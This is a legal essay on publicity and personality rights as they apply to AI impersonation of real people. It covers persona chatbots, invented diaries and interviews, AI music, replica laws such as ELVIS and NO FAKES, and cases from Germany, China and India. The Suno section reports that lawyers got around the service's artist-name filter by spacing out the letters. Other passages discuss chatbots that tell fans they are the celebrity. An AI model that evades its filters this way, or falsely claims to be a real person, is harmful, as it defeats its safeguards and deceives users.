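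Robbins alleges that the chatbots took in his seminars and other copyrighted material and in effect resold it under his name. Mealey's *AI Chatbots Replicate Tony Robbins’ Protected Works, Motivational Speaker Says* (2025) identifies the plaintiffs as his companies and quotes their phrase "digital, commercialized impersonation". According to Maddaus, his companies sued InnoLeap and Mira Muse, the two companies behind YesChat, in federal court in San Diego on 26 June 2025. They claimed trademark violations, false advertising and violation of California's right of publicity. They asked for at least $10 million for unfair competition, $2 million for each trademark violation, and punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff.

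A month later, the defendants had not answered the suit or an earlier demand to stop. Nobody appears to have reported a judgment or settlement since. If the defendants never respond, the court can rule for Robbins by default, but other celebrities would learn very little from that ruling because nobody would have argued the other side.

Robbins's position is still a useful comparison for version D, where a chatbot tells a fan that it is Clara Venning. Gauci asks whether the law can protect a coaching style, but Robbins may not need that protection because the bots use his name. He can also show injury simply, since he lost $99 a month for each customer who chose YesChat over his authorised clone. Venning sells no clone, so she would have to argue about what a licence for one would have cost. The operator would reply that a chatbot discussing her lunch is worth almost nothing.

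### Identity without a name

A name is enough, provided that people know whose it is. The harder cases are those in which the defendant left it out.

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. Section 3344 didn't help Midler, because the voice in the commercial wasn't hers, but a federal appeals court allowed her court-made claim in Midler v. Ford (1988). The court limited its decision to deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice in order to sell a product.

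The same court went further in White v. Samsung (1992). Samsung had run a print advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, an evening gown and jewellery beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. The court did not consider the robot her "likeness" under section 3344, but it held that a jury could find that Samsung had used her identity. Many women have blonde hair and wear gowns, but only White was famous for doing so beside that board. In a well-known dissent, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that White had gained a right over anything that reminded people of her.

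Written words can identify someone in the same way. For years an announcer introduced the television host Johnny Carson with "Here's Johnny". When a Michigan company sold portable toilets under that name and called itself "The World's Foremost Commodian", Carson sued. In 1983 a federal appeals court found that the company had appropriated his identity, even though it had not used his full name or picture.

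None of these cases protects a style alone. Midler's voice, White's job and Carson's introduction each identified one person, whereas thousands of writers share a breezy tone and a preference for short sentences. Schneider lists copying someone's writing style without their name among the risks for companies, and warns that courts have acted where the association with a specific individual was unequivocal. Style alone is rarely distinctive enough to create that association.

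New York's law is even narrower, because sections 50 and 51 protect only the attributes they list. These include voice, but not style or identity in general. Schneider notes that the voice actors who sued Lovo over AI copies were able to continue with their publicity claims. In 2018 the state's highest court dismissed a suit by the actress Lindsay Lohan over a character in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The judges accepted that a computer-made figure could be a portrait, but found that this character was only a generic woman in her twenties. A suit over the diary of a generic health-conscious actress would probably fail too.

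### Isbell v. Suno

A lawsuit over AI music will test this line between identity and style. In August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno, whose software generates songs from written requests. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) accuses Suno of building musicians' identities into its model and letting customers request them by name, but makes no copyright claim.

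The plaintiffs' lawyers collected dozens of examples by typing names into Suno. The name of Ed Calle, a Florida saxophonist and one of the plaintiffs, produced Latin jazz and a picture of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees. Suno has a filter against such requests, but the lawyers got past it by putting spaces between the letters. Michael Jackson's name, typed that way, produced two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk" with a picture of a white glove. The complaint also includes Tom Waits, who won his case against Frito-Lay over an imitation of his voice. His name, typed with spaces, produced a blues song in which the plaintiffs say they hear his famous growl.

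The musicians suing Suno call the name a "retrieval key". They argue that because the customer entered only the name, everything recognisable in the result must come from choices Suno made when it built the product. They concede that a single detail, such as the blue bandana in a song produced from Snoop Dogg's name, would not identify anyone. They rely on the combination of details, as in the case of Vanna White's robot. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* quotes them as claiming no ownership of "any genre, style, or musical idea".

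On 3 November Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, as Klein (2026) reports in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. Suno argues that using a name in a request is like a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and that the First Amendment protects this as free speech. It says that customers can't prompt the model directly with a musician's name, because the software replaces the name with descriptions, such as new wave, synth-pop and pop rock for "Duran Duran". It also argues that federal copyright law overrides the musicians' claims, because Congress chose to leave style unprotected and the states can't protect it under another name. The judge had not ruled when Klein reported the motion.

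The copyright argument is strong against a claim to a style, but the musicians say they are claiming something else. If style doesn't count, it is hard to say what remains of Isbell's identity in a song without his name. Michael Jackson could easily be identified by his glove and moonwalk. Ed Calle's identifying features are a saxophone and a palm tree, which would fit many Florida musicians. FindLaw calls the legal theory ambitious, and it seems more ambitious for the plaintiffs than for the superstars in their examples.

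The case only partly tests whether a person can be identified without being named, because the customer usually types the name. In one exception, the lawyers entered "smooth criminal", the title of a Jackson song, and got a picture of a man in a white suit like the one Jackson wore in the video.

A website publishes Version E of the diary with no name attached. The website may have asked a model for a diary by Clara Venning and left her name off the page. In that case, if Isbell wins and Section 230 doesn't shield the provider, Venning could argue that the provider used her identity by answering the request. She would still have trouble with a claim against the website, because its readers never see her name. If the website instead asked for a diary by a health-conscious actress, nobody used Venning's identity.

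The text describes someone who fasts, takes capsules and has a daughter, which could fit many actresses. The invented details weaken Venning's claim further, since she has never discussed her diet and the public has no reason to connect an eighteen-hour fast with her. Accurate details would strengthen her claim. If the diary mentioned her best-known role, the village where she famously lives and a phrase she uses in every interview, readers might recognise her as easily as they recognised Vanna White. She could then sue under California's court-made law if the website was also selling something. Claims under section 3344 and New York's statute would probably still fail, because the diary contains nothing that either statute lists.

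### The defences, tried on versions B and D

The law allows some unapproved uses of a name, because journalism and biography would be impossible without them. Section 3344 exempts uses in connection with news, public affairs and sports accounts. New York courts don't treat reporting on matters of public interest as trade, even though newspapers make money from it. Both rules cover entertainment news, so the magazine in version B may report on Venning's new film without asking her.

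A California appeals court held in Eastwood v. Superior Court (1983) that the news exemption doesn't cover falsehoods that a publisher prints knowingly or recklessly. In 1982, the National Enquirer had run a story about Clint Eastwood in a love triangle and advertised it with his name and picture. Eastwood said the story was false. New York's highest court had already refused to protect a children's biography of Warren Spahn that contained made-up conversations.

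The magazine can point to its label, which says that AI wrote the diary. Christopher Porco, a convicted murderer, sued the Lifetime channel under New York's statute over a television film about his crime. An appeals court ruled against him in 2021, partly because the film told viewers that it was a dramatisation and that some of it was fictional. The magazine is at least as open with its readers, but its diary, unlike the film, isn't based on real events. An editor who built the diary from Venning's real interviews, as Esquire Singapore did with Mackenyu's, would be closer to Lifetime's position than one who gave the model only her name.

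California courts also ask whether the use is transformative, which depends on how much the work adds to the celebrity's identity. The test comes from Comedy III v. Saderup (2001), in which an artist had sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The state's supreme court said that the Constitution protects a work that uses the celebrity as raw material for something new, but not one that gives the customer essentially just a depiction of the celebrity. In a close case, a court can ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. The artist lost because his drawing, though skilful, was a conventional portrait. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains.

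Version D looks more like the T-shirt than the worms. Its operator could argue that the chatbot adds a great deal, since it composes new sentences for each fan and invents almost everything in them. Activision made a similar argument when the band No Doubt sued it over a music game. The band had licensed its members' images, but players could unlock the characters and make them perform other people's songs. A California appeals court held in 2011 that the game was not transformative, despite the creative setting around the characters, because they were realistic copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous.

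The chatbot's inventions also make the copy more convincing. When it mentions avocado on rye, the fan takes this as Venning's lunch, not as a comment on her. A chatbot that answered as Clara Venning, captain of a pirate ship, would have a much better defence. A free chatbot run by a hobbyist would too, at least against section 3344 and the New York statute, which both require a commercial use. The hobbyist might still be liable under the court-made claim because it includes the words "or otherwise".

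Finally, novels, films and plays have long portrayed real people, and their makers generally don't need permission. The court that rejected Olivia de Havilland's false light claim over *Feud* also rejected her publicity claim. It said the makers had no legal duty to buy her consent, even if doing so was customary in Hollywood, and it found the drama transformative in any case.

The magazine's best defence of version B is probably creative freedom. It can call the diary a short piece of fiction about celebrity, as Esquire Singapore linked its interview to the theme of "Echoes". Venning would reply that the diary just lists her meals, unlike *Feud*, which was a scripted drama with a cast and a view of Hollywood. Judges don't like to grade works by quality, so the magazine would probably win, though its case would be stronger if the diary had a point to make. The operator in version D can hardly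 call the chatbot fiction, because the chatbot tells fans it is real.

### What a successful claim is worth

Section 3344 guarantees a winning plaintiff $750, or the loss she can prove if that is greater. If 300 of Grammarly's experts each received the minimum, Superhuman would owe

300 × $750 = $225,000

California's minimum of $750 each would total $225,000 for the 300 people. Grammarly claims to earn $700 million a year, according to Angwin's *Class Action Complaint*, so it takes in that much in under three hours. The total is also less than a twentieth of the $5 million that must be at stake under the class action rule she relies on. Some of the 300 might not receive even the minimum, because New York's statute doesn't have one and courts usually apply the law of the plaintiff's home state. Angwin argues that California law should apply nationwide because Superhuman built and ran the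 feature there. If the judge disagreed and only 60 of the 300 lived in California, the guaranteed total would fall to $45,000.

The minimum also does not increase with the number of uses. In Miller v. Collectors Universe (2008), a company issued 14,060 certificates bearing an autograph expert's name without his consent. He sought $750 for each, or about $10.5 million, but a California appeals court held that he was entitled to $750 in total. An operator whose chatbot impersonates Venning to ten thousand fans would presumably owe her the same minimum as one whose chatbot reached a single fan.

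Section 3344 lets a plaintiff claim the profits from the use of her identity, in addition to the minimum. She has to prove only the revenue, and the defendant then has to prove its costs. In version C, if the diary brought in $100,000 from supplement buyers and the minimum were the only penalty, the company could pay Venning and keep $99,250. If she can also claim the profits, the company has little reason to run the page.

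The parties will argue over how much of the revenue came from the name. Suppose 50,000 people paid $12 a month for the seven months that Expert Review was available, for a total of $4.2 million. Most of them presumably wanted help with their grammar. If a tenth of the revenue came from the experts' names, the class could claim $420,000, minus costs, on top of the $225,000. Robbins could have a harder time. If a court divided YesChat's revenue equally among its 200,000 chatbots, his eleven would account for about a fifth of a cent of each $40 subscription. He could recover far more by proving lost sales, since a thousand customers who gave up his own clone for a year would have cost him nearly $1.2 million.

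Having to hand over all the profits from a chatbot may not deter a company if most celebrities never sue. Suppose a company runs ten unauthorised chatbots, each imitating a different celebrity and earning the same profit, and only one celebrity sues. After handing over the profits from that chatbot, the company still has nine tenths of its gains. Punitive damages would have to be nine times the profits from that one chatbot to remove the rest.

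California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Tom Waits met that standard against Frito-Lay and its advertising agency, and the jury awarded him $2 million in punitive damages on top of $375,000 in compensation for the imitation of his voice. Venning would have good evidence of bad faith against an operator who instructed a chatbot to say it was her. The words "inspired by" make bad faith harder to show against Superhuman. Angwin has not specifically asked for punitive damages, but she wants Superhuman to hand over everything it earned from using the experts' names.

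## Digital-replica laws and why they mostly miss written text

Julia Angwin's lawsuit against Grammarly's owner relies on decades-old law. Since 2024, Tennessee, California and New York have passed laws on AI imitations of people, and Congress is considering a national one. Most of the new provisions protect a person's voice and appearance, so they would not help Angwin, whose name Grammarly put on written advice.

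The idea of a digital replica fits a fake song or video, which persuades people because it looks or sounds like the person. A typed sentence such as "I don't eat until one" looks the same whoever wrote it, and readers connect it with Clara Venning only because her name is above it.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect on 1 July 2024. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024) marks its changes to the state's 1984 statute, which already covered the use of a person's name, photograph or likeness to advertise, sell or raise funds. The new act added voice to that list and created two further claims:

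- against anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it
- against anyone who knowingly distributes an unauthorised tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness

Neither new claim mentions a name, and a likeness requires an image. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) defines "voice" as "a sound in a medium", so the term doesn't include a writer's voice.

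If the operator of version D, the persona chatbot, advertises a paid service called "Chat with Clara Venning", the older part of the statute probably applies, because the operator is using her name to sell something. If a hobbyist runs the chatbot for free, Venning probably has no claim in Tennessee over the text. But if the hobbyist adds a synthetic copy of her voice, the first new claim applies even if the chatbot gives fans exactly the same diary, because that claim doesn't require a commercial purpose for a voice.

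Adding her photograph makes less difference, because an image counts as a likeness under the statute only when someone uses it for commercial purposes. The claim against tools wouldn't help either, because a chatbot that displays text beside a photograph doesn't produce photographs.

### What California's SB 683 changed

SB 683, which California's governor signed on 10 October 2025, did not extend liability to digital replicas. Commentators disagree on this, and a law firm's note, Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025), says that it did. The bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 683* (2025), contains two alternative versions of section 3344, the state's publicity statute. Only the second says that a voice or likeness includes a digital replica, and it could take effect only if another bill, SB 11, also became law. The governor vetoed SB 11 three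 days after signing SB 683, and the veto stood (LegiScan, *CA SB11*).

That sentence would have mattered for voices, because section 3344 did not cover an imitation of Bette Midler's voice. SB 11 would have brought AI copies under the statute. Without it, plaintiffs must rely on California's court-made claim or persuade a court to read the statute differently.

SB 683 did change how quickly a plaintiff can get something removed. It lets her ask for an injunction, and if a judge grants a temporary order before hearing the other side, the defendant has two business days to comply unless the order sets a different deadline. Courts could already grant injunctions, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so the deadline is the main change.

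SB 683 does more for written text than the replica laws do, because it applies to section 3344, which covers names. Venning could ask a judge to order the supplement company in version C to take down its sales page within days, before many customers had started to fast. She would have to show why the matter was too urgent to wait for a hearing. SB 683 would not help her against a hobbyist, because the statute requires a commercial use.

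California had also passed two replica laws in 2024. AB 2602 limits contracts that let a producer replace a performer with a digital replica, and AB 1836 lets heirs sue over replicas of dead people in films and sound recordings. Both laws cover voices and appearances, so neither gives a living actress a claim over a diary that a language model writes as her.

### New York's laws on contracts and the dead

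New York has taken a similar approach. A law on contracts for making and using digital replicas has been in effect since January 2025, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. Another law, section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law, protects the dead. Amendments that took effect on 11 December 2025 widened that section's definition of a digital replica, according to the law firm MSK. Mondaq's *New York State of Mind* says the old definition covered only a computer-generated "electronic performance". The new one covers highly realistic representations of a voice or visual likeness, according to BillTrack50's summary.

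Venning is alive, so she would have to use the state's older statute, which covers her name only in advertising or trade.

Apart from its rules on replicas, Section 50-f forbids using a dead personality's name on products or in advertising without the heirs' consent (Justia, *2022 New York Laws*, 2022). If any of the dead experts whose names Grammarly used lived in New York when they died and had commercially valuable names, their heirs might have a claim that Angwin's lawsuit does not cover.

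### The Copyright Office's advice and what Congress did with it

In July 2024 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, recommended a federal law on digital replicas in *Digital Replicas*, the first part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The Office defined a digital replica as a video, image or audio recording that realistically but falsely depicts someone, which excludes written text. The law would protect everyone, not just famous people, and would cover non-commercial uses. Liability would depend on knowingly distributing a replica, so making one in private would be legal. People could license their rights but not sell them outright.

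Artists had also asked for protection against AI imitations of their style. The Office took the complaint seriously but advised against including style for now. It reasoned that existing law already offers some help against deceptive imitation, and that there are good reasons not to let anyone own a style, since artists learn from one another. It was willing to reconsider if existing law proved inadequate.

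This is a good reason to leave alone version E, the diary with no name on it, but not a good reason to leave out version D, because a ban on passing off invented words as Venning's would still let everyone write in her style.

Since then Congress has passed one law on the subject, which makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. On 13 January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of explicit deepfakes sue, but the House has not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Neither measure covers written text such as an invented diary.

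The broader bill is the NO FAKES Act, whose 2026 version is the fourth in about three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 18 June (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Some senators on the committee still had free-speech concerns about it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

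On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz objected, though he had voted for the bill in committee. He was worried about satire such as The Onion's and about the AI images that President Trump shares. The bill's co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Neither chamber appears to have passed it since.

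### What NO FAKES would cover

The current text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. The replica must be in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not perform or appear, or in one that materially alters a real performance. The bill does not define "voice", but a court would be unlikely to accept an argument that it includes a writer's voice, because the definition of a digital replica is about recordings and performances.

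A genuine photograph isn't a digital replica either, because it is not computer-generated. Esquire Singapore printed real photographs of Mackenyu beside invented answers. Even if NO FAKES had been in force and had applied to the magazine, neither the photographs nor the answers would have counted as a digital replica.

Adding a cloned voice to version D could make its operator liable under the bill, because the operator would be making a replica available and marketing a product designed to produce it. A company that did this knowingly would owe Venning at least $25,000, and an individual at least $5,000. Neither would owe her anything under the bill for a text-only version. A licence for a speaking clone would also have to be in writing and describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, which might prevent disputes like the one CarynAI could have caused over sexual conversations. The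 bill would not require such a licence for a text-only clone.

For version D, the table covers only the new provisions. Venning may still have a claim under the older laws if the operator is using her name to make money.

| New provisions | Text only | Text and a real photograph | Text and a synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act's two new claims | No | Only if the use is commercial | Yes |
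| California's 2024 replica laws | No | No | No |
| California's SB 683 (faster removal) | Only if the use is commercial | Only if the use is commercial | Only if the use is commercial, and perhaps only for her name |
| New York's replica laws | No | No | No |
| NO FAKES Act (not yet law) | No | No, unless AI made the picture | Yes |

### Whether Congress should protect names too

In a New York Times essay quoted by the blog FlowingData, Angwin calls for a federal right of publicity, because some states protect only celebrities and some forbid only the use of a person's identity in advertising. She finds NO FAKES too narrow because it leaves out names in text services such as Grammarly, and the bill's definition confirms this. She also mentions a Senate proposal, the SAFE Act, that protects names, but only those of student athletes.

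Her proposal is problematic because people need to use names far more than they need to use cloned voices. A newspaper can report on Venning without synthesising her voice, but not without printing her name. If Congress simply added names to NO FAKES, every critic and biographer would depend on the bill's exceptions. Angwin could reply that Congress need only forbid attributing invented words to a real person. That would leave most journalism alone, but it could still restrict novelists and satirists, who often invent words for real people.

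Authors Alliance argues that no new law is needed because state law already gives Angwin a remedy. But Angwin has close to the easiest possible case, since a rich defendant put her exact name on a paid feature, and even she hasn't won yet. Someone whose name appears on a free chatbot has much less to rely on. Authors Alliance also worries that a federal law overriding state law would favour well-connected interests. NO FAKES, however, would displace only certain state claims about voices and visual likenesses, so states could still pass their own laws on written text.

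Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who studies the right of publicity, worries about adding to the overlapping laws she calls the "identity thicket." Authors Alliance quotes her hope that a federal law would "thin out" the thicket. NO FAKES would do little of that, because it keeps state claims that existed on 2 January 2025. Holland & Knight cites the ELVIS Act as an example of a state law the bill would leave in place. New York changed its law in December 2025, after the cutoff, so the bill might override part of those changes.

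For written text, though, the overlap is very uneven. The supplement company in version C faces several strong claims, while the hobbyist in version D may face none. Congress could answer much of Rothman's objection by writing a law that covers only cases like the hobbyist's.

Rothman also warns that rights after death could "force the commercialization of the dead". Under NO FAKES, heirs would keep the right for ten years. They could then renew it every five years, up to 70 years after the death, but only by showing that they had recently made public use of the person's voice or likeness. A family that chose not to use a dead actress's voice or likeness would lose the right, and strangers could then copy her. The committee eased this problem by counting the continued sale of her films as public use. The change covers recordings and audiovisual works but not books, so it would do little to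 help a novelist's family.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, objects to NO FAKES because it fears platforms will remove lawful speech to be safe. A platform that takes down a post after a complaint avoids liability, while one that leaves it up risks at least $25,000 if the complaint turns out to be right. The person who posted it can object only by providing a notarised signature and agreeing to be sued in federal court, and the platform may still choose not to restore the post. A court clerk must also order the platform to identify an anonymous poster if the complainant's paperwork is in order.

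The bill has exceptions for news, satire and parody, and anyone who complains without considering them in good faith could owe $25,000 or more. This penalty should discourage careless complaints, but it gives platforms no reason to risk liability by keeping a user's parody online.

Extending the system to text would make the problem worse. A platform can at least listen to a cloned voice and check whether Venning ever made the recording, but it can't tell from a typed diary whether she wrote it and would probably take her word. A celebrity could then have a genuine but embarrassing interview removed by denying that she gave it. The bill's method for stopping re-uploads, matching the digital fingerprints of exact copies, also wouldn't work against a chatbot that writes a new diary for every fan.

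A narrower law could avoid most of these objections by covering only invented text that someone knowingly presents as a real person's own words, leaving disputes to courts, and accepting a clear AI label as a defence. Under NO FAKES, by contrast, disclosing the use of AI is no defence. The narrower law would cover version D even when the chatbot is free, but not labelled fiction or obvious parody. It would also have given Mackenyu no claim, because Esquire Singapore labelled every answer.

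## Personality rights and labelling duties outside the United States

German courts have awarded money for invented interviews since the 1960s, without any statute on AI or digital replicas. In April 1961 an illustrated weekly ran a front-page interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, that seemed to reveal much about her private life. A freelance journalist had made it all up, and the publisher printed it without checking whether it had taken place. In July the magazine printed a short denial from her inside another story about her.

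Soraya sued for violation of her personality right and won 15,000 marks. Two higher courts upheld the award. The publisher then challenged the award as unlawful before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected the complaint in 1973 in *BVerfGE 34, 269*, usually called the Soraya decision.

The publisher accepted that Soraya had a personality right but disputed whether she could receive money for its violation. German courts had derived the right in the 1950s from the first two articles of the post-war constitution, which protect human dignity and the free development of one's personality. The Civil Code allowed compensation for non-financial harm only where a statute provided for it, and none did for violations of personality. Judges had begun to depart from this limit in 1958, in the case of a well-known horseman whose picture had been used to advertise a sexual stimulant. The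 Constitutional Court approved this departure, reasoning that judges may correct a code that falls short of the constitution's values.

In Germany, a plaintiff gets money for a violation of personality rights only if the violation is serious and the defendant is badly at fault. The courts wanted awards to make such violations expensive, but an earlier award of 15,000 marks may have been too small to do so. In 1992 the magazine Bunte printed an invented interview with Princess Caroline of Monaco. In 1994 Germany's highest civil court held that her award should take into account what the publisher stood to gain, and a Hamburg court then gave her 180,000 marks for that interview and related stories.

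The German right, unlike an American right of publicity, would let Clara Venning control what she appears to have said, whether or not anyone profits from it. A publisher's commercial motive can increase the compensation she receives, but she could also have a claim against a hobbyist who runs the persona chatbot in version D for free.

### Invented words that do no damage

A false quotation can violate the German personality right even if nobody thinks less of the person quoted. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980) concerned Erhard Eppler, who led the Social Democrats in Baden-Württemberg. For the 1976 state election, the Christian Democrats gave their speakers a model speech claiming that he wanted to test how much strain the economy could take. Eppler denied ever saying this and asked for an injunction.

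The court agreed that the remark was not dishonourable and would not turn the public against him. But it held that people have the right to decide how they appear in public, including whether and how to share their own statements. A false quotation violates this right if it interferes with the public image the person has chosen. Judges may not dismiss the claim just because the quotation sounds like something the person would say, since they would then be choosing that person's image themselves.

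This would help Venning with the diary, which is hard to challenge under defamation law because it is inoffensive. If she has deliberately kept her diet private, an invented account of it overrides that choice, even if it makes her sound pleasant. The lemon water alone might still be too trivial to support a claim. Courts award money only for serious violations, so she might get only an order to stop publishing the diary.

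Eppler lost his case because he couldn't prove that he had never made the remark. The court left the burden of proof on him but eased it by requiring the other side, the Christian Democrats, to specify when, how and to whom he had supposedly made it. They had done so, and the lower court couldn't tell who was right. A magazine that got its quotations from a language model would be in a much worse position because it couldn't name any such occasion.

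The Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll* decision, issued the same day in 1980, dealt with distorted quotations. After terrorists murdered a senior Berlin judge in 1974, a television commentator accused the novelist Heinrich Böll of helping to prepare the ground for violence. The commentator claimed that Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap" and had accused it of hunting terrorists without mercy. Germany's highest civil court overturned an award of 40,000 marks to Böll, partly because an average reader could defensibly have understood his work in roughly that way.

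The Constitutional Court set that judgment aside. It held that freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation, and that a critic who interprets ambiguous words must make clear that the reading is an interpretation. It reasoned that a quotation is especially damaging because it seems to make the person testify against himself. This is stricter than the American rule from Masson, under which altered words count as false only if they materially change the meaning.

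The Böll decision also gives some support to the magazine in version B, which states that AI wrote Venning's diary, because readers who see the label know they aren't reading a quotation. But a label is not a complete defence in Germany. In 2007 the Constitutional Court upheld a ban on Maxim Biller's novel *Esra*, although it was openly fiction, because readers could recognise his former partner in it and it described her intimate life. A labelled diary about avocado on rye is probably lawful. If the model added an eating disorder or a quarrel with her daughter, the diary might be unlawful despite the label.

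### The Schumacher interview

No German court appears to have ruled on a celebrity interview that a language model invented. The best-known German example, which involved the seven-time Formula One champion Michael Schumacher, ended in a payment. Schumacher has not appeared in public since he suffered a severe brain injury while skiing in December 2013, and his family says almost nothing publicly about his condition.

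The weekly Die Aktuelle put Michael Schumacher's face on the cover of its 15 April 2023 edition and announced "the first interview". Baker (2024), in *Michael Schumacher's family wins compensation for fake AI 'interview'*, quotes the magazine's promise of "No meagre, nebulous half-sentences from friends. But answers from him!" In the answers, Schumacher appeared to describe months in an artificial coma, a horrible time for his wife and children, and the hospital team that had brought him back to them.

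The magazine asked only at the end of the article whether he had really said all this himself, and then explained that the interview came from a website that "has to do with artificial intelligence". The words "it sounds deceptively real" on the cover were a hint, but a hurried shopper could easily take them as praise for a scoop.

Even the disclosure at the end of the article was misleading. *Michael Schumacher's family is planning legal action against a German tabloid* (Gordon, 2023) reports that the article suggested a relative, a carer or even Schumacher himself, "from the hospital bed", might have trained the chatbot. A reader could therefore know that software had produced the words and still think they contained real news about his health. The screenshots in the magazine, however, appear to come from Character.ai, where any user can set up a persona.

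Schumacher's family said it would take legal action. On 21 April the magazine's publisher, Funke, apologised and removed the editor-in-chief, Anne Hoffmann (DW, *German editor fired over AI-created Schumacher 'interview'*, 2023). In May 2024 the press reported that the family had received €200,000.

The magazine paid the family under a settlement, according to the fullest account, Jedikovska's *German magazine in £170k payout over AI-generated Schumacher interview*. The settlement came to light in a separate case that Hoffmann had brought over her dismissal. Other reports described the payment differently. The Irish Times wrote that the family had won their legal action, and Sports Illustrated's *Michael Schumacher* said that the magazine had been "ordered to pay". The confusion probably began with the family's spokeswoman, who confirmed both a judgment of the Munich Labour Court and a settlement,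 according to Cyprus Mail's *Schumacher's family win compensation for AI interview* (2024). German labour courts hear disputes between employers and employees, so the judgment concerned Hoffmann's job.

The labour court ruled for Hoffmann, finding her dismissal disproportionate, partly because Funke had kept important information from her. Funke and Schumacher's family had discussed ending the magazine's coverage of him in return for a smaller compensation payment, but nobody told Hoffmann, who kept running stories about him. If those talks began before the AI interview, as Jedikovska's report seems to imply, the €200,000 may not have been compensation for that article alone. Funke had appealed the ruling by the time Jedikovska wrote her report.

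Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether the interview violated Schumacher's personality right. The family would have had a very good case because Die Aktuelle, like the weekly that published Soraya's interview, used invented statements about a person's private life to sell copies. These statements concerned a brain injury that the family had kept private for nine years. A defamation claim would have been weak because the statements were sympathetic.

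But German law doesn't punish every misleading cover. In 2015 Schumacher's wife, Corinna, lost a case against the same magazine. It had put her picture on the cover with a headline about a new love that made her happy, although the story inside was about her daughter. The headline misled readers about Corinna Schumacher's life, but it contained no made-up quotes from her.

### An AI companion in Beijing

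Chinese law also treats identity as a matter of dignity, and the Beijing Internet Court has applied that law to a persona chatbot. The case concerned a bookkeeping app that let users create an "AI companion" and choose its name, picture and relationship to them, such as boyfriend or mother. Many users chose a well-known public figure surnamed He. The company's algorithm sorted these companions by type of relationship and recommended the one based on He to other users.

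China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* gives the court's summary in translation. Users "trained" the companion by uploading text, pictures and animated expressions, and some helped review the material, which the app then filtered and sorted. During a chat, the app sent users pictures of He and "sultry phrases", chosen to suit the topic and the companion's personality.

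He relied on his rights to his name and likeness, and on general personality rights, which in China rest on personal freedom and dignity. The court found that the company had violated all three and ordered it to apologise publicly and compensate him for emotional and economic losses. The company appealed and then withdrew its appeal. If a defendant refuses to apologise, the Chinese Civil Code lets the court publish the judgment at the defendant's expense, so the public can learn that the words weren't the celebrity's.

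General personality rights matter most for written text. The Beijing court found a violation of them because users could easily feel they were having a real conversation with He. A text-only chatbot that tells fans it is Clara Venning would create the same feeling and would also use her name. She would probably succeed on both her right to her name and her general personality rights without a picture, although the court judged the name, pictures and dialogue together.

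The company argued in effect that its users were responsible. The court disagreed because the company's design and algorithms had encouraged and organised the uploads, which made it a content provider rather than a neutral supplier of technology. China Justice Observer's *Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights* (2022) reports that China's Supreme People's Court selected the case as a "typical case" in April 2022. Such cases don't bind other courts but do guide them. This one offers less guidance on language models in one respect, because the app drew on phrases that its users uploaded, whereas a language model composes most of its sentences itself.

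Chinese courts can find a violation of personality rights even when only the person depicted sees the material. In another case in the Beijing court's collection, a man used AI to turn a woman's profile picture into degrading images. He posted one to a chat group and sent others only to her, and the court held that the private messages violated her general personality rights. The decision probably wouldn't extend to the fan in version A, who keeps the diary private, never sends it to Venning and isn't trying to humiliate her.

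The court has also declined to treat everything recognisable about a person as part of their identity. In one case, a company replaced the face of a blogger in his videos on ancient Chinese style but kept his costume, hair, make-up and movements. The court held that this did not violate his right to his likeness, though it did misuse his personal information. By analogy, the unnamed diary in version E would probably not infringe Venning's personality rights merely by sounding like her.

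### The Delhi High Court's orders

Indian courts act faster, but so far mostly through temporary orders. In May 2024 the actor Jackie Shroff sued many defendants in Delhi, including sellers of posters and T-shirts, video makers, a restaurant with his registered trademark "Bhidu" in its name, and Reclation Technologies, which hosted an unlicensed chatbot of him. The Delhi High Court's *Jaikishan Kakubhai Saraf alias Jackie Shroff v. The Peppy Store & Ors* (2024) lists the rights he claimed: personality and publicity rights, copyright and performers' rights, trademarks, and protection against passing off (misleading customers about who is behind a product).

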